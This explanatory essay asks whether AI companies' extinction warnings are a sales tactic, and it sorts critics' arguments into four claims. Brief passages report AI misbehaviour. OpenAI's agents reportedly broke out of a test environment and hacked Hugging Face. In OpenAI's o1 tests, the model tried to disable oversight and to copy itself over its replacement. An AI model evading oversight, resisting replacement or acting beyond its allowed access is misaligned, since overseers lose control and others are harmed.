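# Are AI doom warnings and AI hype one campaign? The accusation, the evidence and the rival explanation

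## The accusation and the four claims inside it

Companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) promise cures and abundance, and some of their leaders and researchers also warn that it could kill everyone. A doom warning is a public statement that advanced AI could kill most or all people, or permanently take control from them. Hype is promotion that overstates what a technology can do or will soon do. Critics with quite different politics hold that the two form one campaign. They argue that talk of extinction is advertising, because a product that might end the world must be very powerful. Others hold that the warnings and the promises come largely from different people, with different beliefs and interests, who often work against each other. The dispute is several years old and reached a mass audience in September 2026.

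### The resignation and the reaction

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. He had worked for about three years on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data, first at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and then for four months at Anthropic. He accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and of "gambling with our lives". He wrote that AI's own developers sincerely believe it could wipe out humanity before the decade is over, and added, "This is not a marketing stunt." He called the companies' safety work too weak for the pressure around it but not fake, as Stanciuc (2026) stressed in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. He also said that researchers who see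 the hazard carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop.

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what people intend), replied within a day, while still working there. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes him as writing, "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans." He put the chance above 10% within the next decade and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. His colleague Samuel Marks added that more senior employees were more concerned. The Daily Wire, a conservative outlet, also quoted Hubinger as saying that he thought the risk from present models was low. He was worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI takes over the work of making better AI.

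*The AI safety vibe shift* (Newton, 2026) reports that by 10 September Coxon's post had 159 million views and Hubinger's had 41 million. Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in May 2024, over much the same worry, drew 6.1 million. Lichtenberg (2026), who made that comparison in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, found little new in the argument. He pointed to an audience that had already turned against data centres, and to what Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which a claim comes to seem more plausible because people keep hearing it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the view counts are not evidence of whether the warning is true.

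Politicians responded quickly. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican who usually argues for beating China in the AI race, called the risk "scary as hell". Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported that Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, described the companies as being in a "blind race to build a death machine first". In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for a multinational treaty on superintelligence. The Daily Wire cited a count of 2 governors, 7 senators and 13 representatives who responded to the post by calling for AI regulation, and only three of them were Republicans. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had already announced a bill earlier that month to ban superintelligence and pause advanced development, and Washington was already uneasy about an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked the website Hugging Face. By 5 October, Coxon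 was due to appear before the New York City Council alongside representatives of large AI companies, The Straits Times reported in *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026).

The accusation of salesmanship came just as fast. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that Anthropic was weeks away from offering shares to the public, at a value that might reach $2 trillion, and that many people read Hubinger's post as either a blunder or "a calculated dose of fear marketing". On the right, The Daily Wire declared, "This was an op." On the left, Josh Marshall wrote in Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Questions From Gary Marcus* that critics of AI were reflexively answering that the companies were just trying to scare people, a response he thought too easy.

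### Who warns and who promotes

The accusation "They only say it to sell AI" leaves unclear who "they" are. At least seven groups take part in the argument, and evidence about one often has very little bearing on another.

The leaders of frontier AI companies, the firms that train the most capable models, both warn about AI and promote it. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI are the usual examples, and they have products to sell and investors to satisfy. Safety staff, including Hubinger and Marks, are paid by the same firms but work on what could go wrong. Coxon fits neither description, since he helped make the models more capable. Motives differ even within one company. The Algorithmic Bridge describes two kinds of believer at the AI companies, those who go to work because they think AI will kill us without them and those who go because they think AI will save us thanks to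 them.

Independent safety researchers and campaigners argue, as Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* summarises it, that without more regulation the industry could build systems it cannot control. This group includes Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who left Google in 2023 to speak freely, and small advocacy groups such as Encode AI. Their relations with the AI companies can be bad. After someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, blamed the rhetoric of "doomers", The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. That would be a strange accusation if the companies and the campaigners were running a joint campaign.

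Chip and cloud firms sell the computing power that every AI developer needs, and they gain when the whole industry grows. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, has clashed with Amodei in public (Fortune, 2025). Investors are split. Marc Andreessen, whose firm has put billions into AI companies including OpenAI, has called safety critics "a cult" (Fortune, 2024). Jaan Tallinn, a creator of Skype, holds a stake in Anthropic but also funds campaigners who want to slow AI down.

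Present-harm critics hold that AI's existing harms, such as discrimination, surveillance and labour abuse, deserve the attention that extinction gets. According to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026), the linguist Emily Bender told the BBC in May 2026 that the companies' alarms belong to a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power" and distract from environmental destruction and exploited workers. That month, she and Alex Hanna criticised Sanders's interest in extinction in their podcast episode *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole* (2026).

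Officials are divided. Sanders wants a pause. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, dismissed Coxon's message as a "doom loop", according to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*. David Sacks, who chairs the President's council of science advisers, has for some time accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, in which an industry, or some firms in it, shape rules to serve themselves. 404 Media said that many of the industry's fiercest critics would agree with Sacks that the fear-mongering is self-serving, though they want nearly the opposite policy.

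### Four claims under one slogan

People who call doom warnings a sales pitch may mean any of four things. The *invention claim* is that AI companies made up extinction risk to sell their products. The *coordination claim* is that the people warning about AI and the people promoting it plan their messages together, which is roughly what The Daily Wire alleged when it suggested that Anthropic had "deployed" Coxon.

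An accuser has to prove less to make the *exploitation claim*, which holds that company leaders, whether or not they believe the warnings, choose when and how to voice them for gain. Sacks made this claim when he charged, as Fortune (2026) reported in August, that Anthropic uses fear of AI to get rules that suit Anthropic. The *side-effect claim* is that doom warnings help to sell AI whatever anyone intends. Michael Serazio, who studies media at Boston College, writes that the hand-wringing of Coxon and Amodei is part of the sell, "intentional or not". In *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (Serazio, 2026), he jokes, "If AI can wipe out civilization, it can surely handle some work emails." Critics who repeat the alarm may then be promoting AI too, a habit that the scholar Lee Vinsel named criti-hype.

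Each claim makes different predictions.

| Claim | What we should observe if it is true | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | Warnings start once there is something to sell; insiders privately shrug off what they say in public | Warnings older than the products; private talk as grim as public talk, or grimmer |
| Coordination | Messages, meetings or payments that tie the people who warn to the people who promote, with timing agreed between them | The two camps lobbying against each other; promoters caught off guard by a warning |
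| Exploitation | Leaders warn more before share sales, launches and votes, and less when a warning would cost them; the rules they ask for fall hardest on rivals | Leaders warning at moments when it hurts them, in the same words to every audience |
| Side-effect | Buyers or investors value AI more highly after a warning, whoever gave it | Demand and valuations that stay flat or fall |

Some of September's facts already bear on the table. Newton notes that Hubinger was giving such warnings in a 2022 talk, before Claude existed. Coxon's post also said that executives soften their words for the press and express more fear in private. That is awkward for the invention claim, because a firm that faked its fear for customers should express more of it in public. Reed Albergotti is a technology editor who says he has long experience of weighing corporate talk. A year earlier, in Albergotti (2025),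 *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, he had judged that Amodei and his co-founder Jack Clark were not faking.

Even if all of that is right and the invention claim fails, Sacks's charge survives, because a leader can believe a warning and still issue it when it is profitable. Coxon's testimony even supports Sacks a little, since executives who tone down their fear for journalists are already fitting the message to the audience. The blogger paddo (2026) makes a related criticism of Amodei in *I Agree With Jacob*. Amodei told CNN on 13 September that he agreed with Coxon far more than he disagreed. But Coxon had suggested that the world might need a temporary ban on improving models, while Amodei had just published a plan to pace development without halting it. In paddo's view, agreeing in this way did not require the company to give anything up.

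The coordination claim rests on different facts. The *Wall Street Journal* ran an exclusive interview 18 minutes before Coxon's thread appeared, and three people from AI-policy groups shared the thread within a quarter of an hour. The Daily Wire traced money for all three groups to Tallinn, through a fund that advises him. Coxon denied on Fox News that he had coordinated with any third party. Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, read the episode as "opportunistic media coordination". Lambert wrote that Coxon arranged the article and probably tipped off advocacy groups, and that nobody expected it to spread as it did. This seems the better reading. The timing points to planning among people who warn about AI, whereas the coordination claim requires them to have planned with people who promote it. The only link offered between the two is an investor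 who funds groups that want to restrain the company he has invested in, and worry explains that at least as well as a plot does. Even if there was no plot, investors may still have liked what they read, so the side-effect claim stands.

The four claims are not fully independent. A company that made up a danger to sell its products is by definition voicing it for gain, so disproving the exploitation claim would also disprove the invention claim, but disproving the invention claim would not disprove the exploitation claim. Proving the side-effect claim would do very little to support the other three, because a warning can raise a share price without anyone intending it.

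### Sincere, useful and true

A warning can be sincere, useful to the person who gives it, and true, or it can be only one of these. Coxon left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, and he told Axios, in *Scoop* (2026), that he no longer had anything to gain from the company's valuation. He still holds equity in OpenAI, and Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon's Media Tour Has Begun* observed that he would have more career choices than he had the week before. None of this shows that he is lying or that he is right.

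Commentators that week combined these properties in different ways without contradicting themselves. Lambert thinks Coxon is sincere but considers complete extinction too unlikely to be worth discussing. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Newport suspects that a quasi-religious ideology drives the companies "outside market interest", and he doubts that agents built on today's language models can become superintelligent on their own. Both men see the warnings as sincere but wrong. The Daily Wire takes roughly the opposite view, that the campaign was manipulative but the concerns still deserve to be taken seriously.

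A speaker's motive affects how far outsiders should rely on their word, especially when outsiders can't check the claim. AI companies work with unreleased models weeks before the public sees them, as Axios points out, so some of their warnings concern progress that nobody else can inspect. Sincerity is also limited evidence, because a sincere speaker may still be guessing. Marshall complained in Talking Points Memo that insiders trade extinction percentages with no framework for assigning them. Whether the danger is real depends on what the systems can do and how well people control them, not on when a company sells shares.

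What conduct can reveal is belief, and a small calculation shows how much. All the numbers in it are invented. Take a company leader who warns of extinction, and two hypotheses: "said only for gain" and "believed". Give each a probability of 50%. The leader now repeats the warning in an interview shortly before a share sale. Someone out only for gain would probably do that, say with probability 0.8. But a believer would probably do it too, say with probability 0.7, since believers also give interviews. With even odds at the start, Bayes' rule (the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence) gives

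0.8 / (0.8 + 0.7) ≈ 0.53

so "said only for gain" rises from 50% to about 53%. The interview looks suspicious and is worth almost nothing as evidence.

Start again from even odds with an employee who gives up valuable shares in order to resign and repeat the warning. Few people would do this on either hypothesis. Say the probability is 0.05 for someone out only for gain and 0.2 for a believer:

0.05 / (0.05 + 0.2) = 0.20

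The probability of "said only for gain" drops to 20% because the act, though unlikely either way, was four times as likely from a believer. Such an act is called a costly signal. It is evidence of belief because it would be too great a sacrifice for someone who did not hold the belief.

A sceptic can dispute the inputs. If sudden fame is worth a lot, the 0.05 might be 0.15, and the result would then be about 43%, barely a change. With the original figures, someone who began 90% sure that the motive was gain would still be 69% sure afterwards, which is one reason why a resignation can convince one reader and not another. "Believed" also covers a leader who means every word but times the warning for the share sale. Evidence that lowers the probability of "said only for gain" to 20% therefore weakens the invention claim but barely affects the exploitation claim.

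## How critics of both alarm and promotion explain the connection

Most writers who have developed the sales-pitch argument at length try to explain how a warning that ought to scare customers away could help a company sell, rather than accusing AI companies of making up the danger. Their explanations differ much more than their headlines do.

### Criti-hype and Merchant's two benefits

Lee Vinsel, who teaches science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word criti-hype in a 2021 essay, *You're Doing It Wrong*, before ChatGPT existed. He defined it as "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype", and complained that academics and journalists took companies' claims about new technology at face value and merely added horror. Belshaw's *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug* connects the idea with what the writer Cory Doctorow calls Meta's "mind-control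 ray". Meta tells investors that its technology is amazingly good at making people buy things, so a critic who warns that Meta controls minds is repeating its pitch to investors.

Vinsel was still criticizing his own profession in 2024. According to *Start Where the Pain Is*, published by Critical Studies of Education & Technology, he complained that progressive academics who denounce technology's harms go on to study emerging inventions that few people use and have not yet hurt anyone.

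Vice's podcast episode *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All*, with Vinsel as its guest, applied the term "criti-hype" to the industry's talk of AI doom. Richard Seymour went further in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), writing that an industry that says its own product could wipe out humanity is "exactly what is meant" by the term. Vinsel's meaning was slightly different, because he was describing critics who repeat the industry's boasts. Such critics are only credulous, which supports no more than the side-effect claim. A company that warns about its own product might be either credulous or calculating, and the term does not distinguish between the two.

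Brian Merchant had made the case against the companies themselves in March 2023, in the Los Angeles Times' *Afraid of AI?* He wrote it the week Elon Musk, Steve Wozniak and hundreds of AI researchers signed an open letter asking for a pause in AI development. Sam Altman had just said that he was "a little bit scared" of what OpenAI was building. Merchant argued that executives' public worries about their own products help sell them in two ways. People want to try something they have heard is frightening, and companies, whose contracts matter far more to OpenAI than $20 subscriptions, buy automation because they fear falling behind. Merchant took the second point from the historian David Noble, who found that managers in the 1970s and 1980s automated their factories largely because they expected competitors to do so, whether or not the machines were much use.

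An extinction warning can make people curious about AI, but the fear of falling behind mostly comes from other claims. A manager who hears that AI will let a rival halve its wage bill has a reason to buy it, but learns nothing about the rival from hearing that AI may kill everyone. Merchant's column does not separate these alarms, and moves from the robot apocalypse to a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI could replace 300 million jobs. It then cites a paper by OpenAI and University of Pennsylvania researchers, who estimated that language models could affect at least half the tasks in about 19% of jobs. Dan Greene, who studies information at the University of Maryland, said of that paper, "You use the new tool to tell its own fortune." Job forecasts fit Noble's history very well, but they are not doom warnings, and evidence that they sell software does not show that talk of extinction does.

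Merchant's other argument was that nobody who sincerely thought a tool was ultra-powerful would attach it to a search engine that billions of people can reach. Altman defended early release as a way for OpenAI to make its mistakes while the stakes are low. Merchant replied that Altman was asking the public to trust a company trying to reach $1 billion in revenue the following year. Merchant was making the exploitation claim, while strongly hinting that the fear was an act.

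### From a warning to a sale

Together, the critics' accounts describe a series of steps, each of which depends on an assumption that could be wrong. A company's warning gets attention, which makes its product seem powerful. That apparent power draws money and talent, and the company comes to look like the only competent guardian.

Marx (2026), in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, argues that stories of rogue agents and coming disaster "generate press and impress potential investors". This assumes that press coverage helps the company, which it probably did in 2023, when few people had an opinion about OpenAI. Merchant (2026), in *The politics and possibilities of ‘AI could kill us all’*, thinks the audience has since changed. He recalls that the public could once dismiss AI executives as eccentric geeks. By September 2026, he writes, people knew more about how the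 companies behave, the burdens their data centres place on the communities that host them, and what AI had already done to other people. The same warnings then reached readers who were ready to be angry.

The argument depends on treating danger as a sign of power, and Serazio explains this step most clearly. He argues that AI companies need people to use AI in every part of life, that people will agree only if the technology is good enough, and that nothing sounds more capable than a machine that could "kill us all". This requires readers to infer usefulness from danger, which makes sense when a product is dangerous because it does its job too well, but not when it is dangerous because of a defect. In *Dear AI Companies*, Newport imagines Ford publishing a handsome report on the risk that its pickup trucks will burst into flames. Nobody would read that report as praise for the engine. AI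 warnings describe both kinds of danger. Evan Hubinger's admission that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, for example, would be an odd way to sell software to a bank that wants it to be dependable.

Serazio himself studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes of entrepreneurial empowerment and efficiency. In the ones he describes, AI helps with a book club, a child's fan letter and a eulogy. So AI companies advertise convenience to ordinary buyers. If fear helps sell AI at all, it is more likely to work on investors and governments.

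A warning of extinction need not deter investors. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an investor accepts a 10% chance of extinction and is choosing between shares in an AI company and shares in a supermarket chain. If everyone dies, both are worthless, so that possibility doesn't affect the choice. The warning also implies that AI may be immensely powerful, which favours the AI company. Say this raises the investor's valuation of the AI shares from 100 to 120. But a warning can also lead to a ban, which would hurt the AI company and not the supermarket. If the investor now sees a 10% chance of a ban that makes the AI shares worthless, their value falls to 108, which is still higher than before the warning. At a 20% chance, it falls to 96, which is lower than before. Serazio fairly asks what all that capital could be paying for, if not the most powerful technology in history, but the question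 leaves out the risk of a ban.

The warnings attract talent in a different way, which Seymour explains better. He does not doubt that Jacob Coxon and Hubinger mean what they say. He explains why anyone would keep building something with a 10% chance of killing everyone: "The risk is the justification." On this reasoning, if conscientious people hold back, reckless people will build it anyway. Seymour notes that such fears helped to justify founding OpenAI in 2015 as a competitor to DeepMind, which Google had recently bought. The argument is powerful for recruitment, but it works only on people who believe the warnings, because an engineer who took them for advertising would have no reason to feel called to the work.

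The same reasoning, addressed to governments, becomes the guardian argument: the danger is real and somebody will build the technology, so it should be us. Newport rejects this argument and calls the companies' habit of publishing frightening scenarios about their own products "doom trolling". He says that if they believe their warnings, they must stop work at once and do everything they can to stop every other laboratory. If they do not believe them, they are "laundering the anxiety of millions" to enrich a few shareholders. This may be right as a moral judgement on the companies, but it is a weak guide to what they believe, because it leaves out the researchers Coxon described, who fear the technology but expect a rival to continue if they stop.

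A company also cannot control what officials conclude. An official who accepts that AI could kill everyone may decide to leave it to the experts, or may want to ban superintelligence, as Bernie Sanders does.

### The tobacco industry's method, reversed

Nicolas Kayser-Bril, head of journalism at the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, makes the most historical version of the charge. *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) begins in December 1953 at the Plaza Hotel in New York, where the heads of several cigarette companies met to discuss the evidence against smoking. They decided to ask for more evidence instead of attacking the findings. Other threatened industries went on to repeat that "more research is needed", and experts for Meta and YouTube were still saying it in March 2026, in litigation over addictive design.

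Kayser-Bril argues that AI companies have reversed the method of casting doubt on harms. They draw attention to enormous future harms, which makes present ones such as discrimination and deepfakes look minor and makes the companies seem the only ones able to control their creations. He cannot think of a precedent, since even the nuclear industry always played down its catastrophes. His evidence is mostly chronological. European Commission documents from 2021 did not list the collapse of society among AI's risks. The open letter calling for a pause came in March 2023, while the European Union (EU) was negotiating its AI Act, and none of the executives who signed it paused anything. By September, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen was repeating a statement on extinction risk signed by the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, and seconds later she praised the companies' voluntary rules. Kayser-Bril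 adds that Musk had used a similar tactic before, when he promoted the hyperloop, an imaginary transport system, to stop plans for a high-speed railway in California.

Official language did change as fast as Kayser-Bril says, but it is harder to establish that the warnings were meant as a diversion. Neither Altman nor Dario Amodei signed the March letter, so the executives who asked for a pause and ignored it were not the ones with the most advanced models. The idea of superintelligent AI was not new to governments either. Kayser-Bril counts American documents from 2016 among those that left out societal collapse, but a White House report of that year did discuss superintelligent AI, and concluded that it should have little influence on current policy. The AI Act, as finally passed, also put extra duties on the most capable general-purpose models, which the Commission's 2021 draft had not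 done, so if the warnings were a diversion, they did not spare the companies from new regulation.

Cigarette companies' public statements were far more reassuring than what they knew. If Coxon is right that AI executives understate their fear in public, they resemble the tobacco industry more than Kayser-Bril's reversal suggests.

Kayser-Bril's comparison with the Plaza Hotel suggests coordination, but his argument does not depend on a conspiracy, and he favours opportunism as the explanation. He writes that the chief executives may have settled on the strategy in a secret meeting in the spring of 2023, but that they more likely "saw the power of the 'existential risk' narrative and pushed ahead".

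### One coin, two phases or one creed

The critics also disagree about how alarm and promotion are connected. Some treat them as a single message, some as stages in a cycle, and some as rival branches of one faith. These explanations can overlap, but they lead to different expectations.

Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna hold the first view, in their book *The AI Con* (2025) and in conversation on KQED's *Beyond the AI Hype Machine*. The book opens with a Senate forum in late 2023 at which Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, asked the guests for their "p(doom)", the probability they put on catastrophe. Hanna thinks this was the wrong question. Bender argues that doomers and boosters both assume that AI is a thing and that it is imminent and inevitable, but doomers expect it to kill us all and boosters expect it to solve all our problems. She calls these "the same position with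 just a different twist at the end". New Lines Magazine's *AI Hype and Panic Are Two Sides of the Same Coin* had made a similar comparison in 2023.

People who share a premise need not share an interest. Two doctors who disagree about whether a drug cures or kills will both say that it is strong, perhaps because it is. Bender's premise about inevitability also fails for many of the people she describes. Campaigners who ask for a pause or a ban do not think the technology is inevitable, or they would have nothing to campaign for. The news site Zeteo paired Marx's essay with one in which the AI researcher Nate Soares argued that people must act on the warning signs immediately.

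The critics' argument depends on a technical judgement that AI lacks the power that both the warnings and the hype attribute to it. Bender describes language models as systems for predicting which bits of words go together. Seymour says that a model has no more goals of its own than a thermostat, and that people who warn of doom start by using "goals" as a convenient description of a system's behaviour and end up treating goals as real causes. If this is right, the warnings are false, whatever the motives of those who give them. But a system does not need an inner life to do damage. Philosophers were still arguing about whether such systems want anything when OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face.

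Hanna adds that the doomers and boosters are often the same people, or at least move in the same circles. Her example is *AI 2027*, a scenario with an ending in which everyone dies. She says its lead author works at OpenAI, though he left in 2024, the year before the scenario appeared. The circles do overlap, as Coxon's career shows, but people also leave them because they disagree.

The subtitle of a New Republic column, *The AI Giants' Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* (2026), presents two phases, with companies like Anthropic warning about AI "and then" raking in tens of billions of dollars. The sequence is accurate but proves little, because a company that warns every few weeks and raises money every few months will always have warned shortly before it raised money. To show that the companies planned the alternation, critics would need some evidence that the mood changed when the companies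 wanted it to. *The New Politics of the AI Apocalypse* (2026) describes a change in mood with a different cause. Late in 2025 even AI executives were talking about a financial bubble, and early in 2026 the mood reversed because the models had suddenly become much better at writing software.

*The TESCREAL bundle* (2024), by the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, gives the fullest statement of the idea that doomers and accelerationists share a creed. The acronym stands for seven movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Followers of the first four look forward, in different ways, to remaking human beings with technology and, in some versions, to spreading through space. Rationalism here means the online community that formed around the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. Effective altruists try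 to do the most good with the resources they have, and longtermists give great weight to the welfare of people in the far future. Gebru and Torres argue that these movements share members, funders and an ideal of human perfection inherited from twentieth-century eugenics, and that together they drive the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could match people in every area. On this account, doomers and accelerationists both expect AGI to determine whether humanity reaches utopia, but disagree about how likely it is to kill everyone on the way.

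Other critics reach similar conclusions without using the acronym. West Coast Stat Views' *AI doomsters and Dial F for Frankenstein* (2026) calls the conflict "a sectarian disagreement" inside a movement that cares mainly about change being big and soon. deBoer, in *The Rage of the AI Guy*, treats extermination and utopia as one "maximalist position". Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, traces the dream of technological salvation to the futurists Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil. The New Lines article traces the fears of Musk and of Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency promoter since convicted of fraud, to LessWrong, the forum Yudkowsky founded in 2009. Its author allows that both men might believe what they say, and that an idea is not wrong just because it comes from a small and obsessive community.

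Critics who trace both the warnings and the hype to a shared creed sometimes overlook that this explanation weakens the charge that the warnings were invented to sell AI. If the people who build AI belong to a movement that has feared and longed for superintelligence for decades, they have a reason to warn that has nothing to do with selling. The explanation also does not account for many of the people who warn about AI. Geoffrey Hinton, for example, came to his fears after a career spent on neural networks, not through LessWrong. And shared origins do not make the two camps allies, since disagreements within a movement can be among the most bitter.

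During 2026, Newport came to favor belief over cynicism as the explanation. His essay on doom trolling left both open. In his September reply to the Anthropic posts, he argued that the systems behind the alarm were a narrow type, agents equipped with hacking tools and left to run for days without supervision. He claimed the companies could drop them with almost no effect on expected revenue, though a company that hopes to sell agents as substitutes for staff would surely dispute that. If he is right, money cannot explain why the companies persist, so he guessed at a quasi-religious motive, the ideology that the writer Adam Becker calls technological salvation. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, Newport allowed that a coming share sale might have pushed OpenAI to chase a good score on the hacking test that led to the Hugging Face attack. But he added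 that the more he talked to sources connected to the companies, the more he believed that futurist ideas drove their recklessness.

A last group of explanations assumes neither a shared ideology nor a deliberate plan. Jacobin's *Don’t Believe the Hype — or Doom — About AI* (2025) treats hype as a structural part of an economy dominated by venture capital. Venture capitalists invest in what a company might become, so anyone who wants their money has to describe a future. Sociologists of technology have studied this for decades under the name "sociology of expectations". Their central finding is that forecasts help to produce what they predict by attracting money and allies and creating obligations. Bender describes an everyday version as "citations to the future", in which a seller excuses a product's current faults by pointing to what it will do later. She thinks AI is the only technology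 that people are expected to judge in this way. A frightening forecast can attract money and allies as a hopeful one does, even when the forecaster is honest, which would explain how warnings could create hype as a side effect.

### Which claim each critic makes

Only one of these writers comes close to saying that the industry made the danger up. Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, presents the destruction of humanity as "a story imposed by the AI industry itself". Even that is ambiguous, because an industry can impose a story it did not invent. Marx's headline attributes a motive, to "fill its pockets", but someone with that motive could still believe in the danger. The table sorts the critics by the claim their argument mainly supports.

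| Critic | What joins alarm to promotion | Main claim | Do the speakers believe it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vinsel | Critics repeat inflated claims | Side-effect | The critics do |
| Merchant, Los Angeles Times | Curiosity, and fear of falling behind | Exploitation | Doubtful |
| Merchant, 2026 | "Doom marketing" to investors, buyers and the state | Exploitation | Many have for years |
| Bender and Hanna, KQED | Shared premises and shared circles | Side-effect, with some exploitation | Mostly left open |
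| Kayser-Bril | Future risk hides present harm | Exploitation; thinks coordination less likely | Doubtful |
| Newport, on doom trolling | Anxiety turned into shareholder value | Exploitation, if they do not believe it | Left open |
| Newport, September | Futurist ideology | None of the four | Yes |
| Seymour, Jacobin | The risk justifies the work and the money | Side-effect | Yes |
| Marx | Press and investors | Exploitation | Doubtful |
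| Serazio | Danger implies power | Side-effect | Does not matter |
| Ball | A story that the industry imposes | Closest to invention | Left open |
| Gebru and Torres | A common ideology | None of the four | Yes |

None of these critics makes coordination the main charge. The more thoroughly a critic explains the link between alarm and promotion, the less the explanation seems to depend on anyone lying. Seymour is a partial exception, because he also describes Hubinger's post as "officially sanctioned, even approved". If Anthropic did approve it, that would be evidence that the company chose an opportune time for it, which would be exploitation.

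### Objections from the critics' own side

Some of the sharpest replies have come from people who also distrust AI companies. In Platformer's *The phony comforts of AI skepticism*, published on 5 December 2024, the technology journalist Casey Newton divided AI's critics into two camps. Outsiders, he wrote, tend to hold that AI "is fake and sucks", while people who work on it or study it closely tend to hold that it is "real and dangerous". Newton sided with the second camp, pointing to ChatGPT's 300 million weekly users and to OpenAI's tests of its model o1. When testers gave o1 information suggesting that it was being monitored and would be shut down for pursuing its goal, it tried to disable the oversight in 5% of cases. When it found memos saying that a new model would replace it, it tried to copy itself over the replacement in 2%. Newton did not think this was a reason to panic, but he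 worried that people who saw every new product as a desperate attempt to keep a swindle going would take comfort in thinking it would all soon collapse.

Gary Marcus, the cognitive scientist Newton had presented as the main representative of the first camp, replied the next day, as Mind Matters recorded. In *Hard-forked! Casey Newton’s distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism*, he called the division a false dichotomy. He argued that an overrated system can still be dangerous, because a machine that can't tell fact from falsehood can produce propaganda, and an army can use an unreliable one to choose targets. He expected AGI to arrive eventually, but not soon and not from language models alone. He would bet heavily on diminishing returns from ever larger models, but he "wouldn't bet the entire species on it", and he wanted work on a global treaty to begin at once.

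Another sceptic, Karpf, argued in *Weighing in on Casey Newton's "AI is fake and sucks" debate* that AI is real but the hype is manufactured. Willison (2024), in *11th December 2024*, noted that Benjamin Riley had counted at least nine kinds of sceptic where Newton had seen one. Disconnect's *Dismissing critics has “real and dangerous” consequences* suggested that the industry "cultivates its own critics", who obscure the root of the problem. This would be a form of coordination if it were documented.

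Language models have improved faster in the two years since than Marcus expected, including at mathematical reasoning. But his logical point still holds that someone can believe both that companies exaggerate what their products do today and that those products may become catastrophic. Showing that a company exaggerates therefore does not settle whether its warning is false. By September 2026 Marcus was calling for a boycott of Anthropic's and OpenAI's consumer products, which suggests that he was not reassured.

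Blix and Glimmer, in *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us*, object from the left. They count "declaring AI doomerism advertising" among the habits that weaken criticism of AI. They argue that calling something hype is a technical claim that the product can't do what the seller promises, and that for many uses it hardly matters whether it can. If a government scans foreign students' posts with AI in order to cancel visas, its mistakes frighten people into silence just as well as its successes do. Employers can use a mediocre tool to push down wages, because workers only need to believe that they are replaceable. Blix and Glimmer agree with Bender and Hanna that such talk is advertising, but say its audience is investors and corporate buyers, while everyone else is "the target of the threat". This usefully corrects Merchant's account of fear, since the same sentence about AI taking over office work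 can appeal to a manager and threaten the staff. They propose asking what companies are using the technology to do instead of whether the companies are exaggerating.

After Coxon's resignation, the argument publicly divided the left. In *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, Futrelle (2026) told readers of The Nation to be afraid and called for aggressive regulation. Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist* set aside the question of extinction and asked why ruthless private companies should have such power when other catastrophes are plainly possible. In the same month as Seymour's essay, Jacobin also published *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026), which treats AI's security dangers as major and the industry's concentrated power as the obstacle to managing them. These writers find the warnings more worrying because of the companies'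 greed, which suggests that nobody inside will act on them.

Merchant still thinks that AI will not exterminate anyone and that the industry is rightly accused of using doom as marketing. But he also thinks the alarm may help the movement against big technology companies, because what those companies are already doing has made people willing to believe the worst of them.

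## How investors, rival companies and officials use the accusation

Many of the people who want AI built faster also call doom warnings self-serving. Merchant and Serazio think the companies use the warnings to sell their products, but most of these critics think the companies want regulation. They say a few large firms frighten governments into writing rules that large firms can afford to follow and start-ups cannot. The same rules would hurt the makers of open models, which anyone can download, run and alter. Investors, rival companies and the President's advisers make this charge.

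### Baptists and bootleggers

The reasoning is older than the AI industry. In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle, who had worked for American regulatory agencies, described an odd alliance behind laws that banned Sunday alcohol sales. Baptists supported the laws because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, gained because the laws shut their legal competitors one day a week. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for the ban, and the bootleggers had money to spend on keeping it. The two groups did not have to coordinate.

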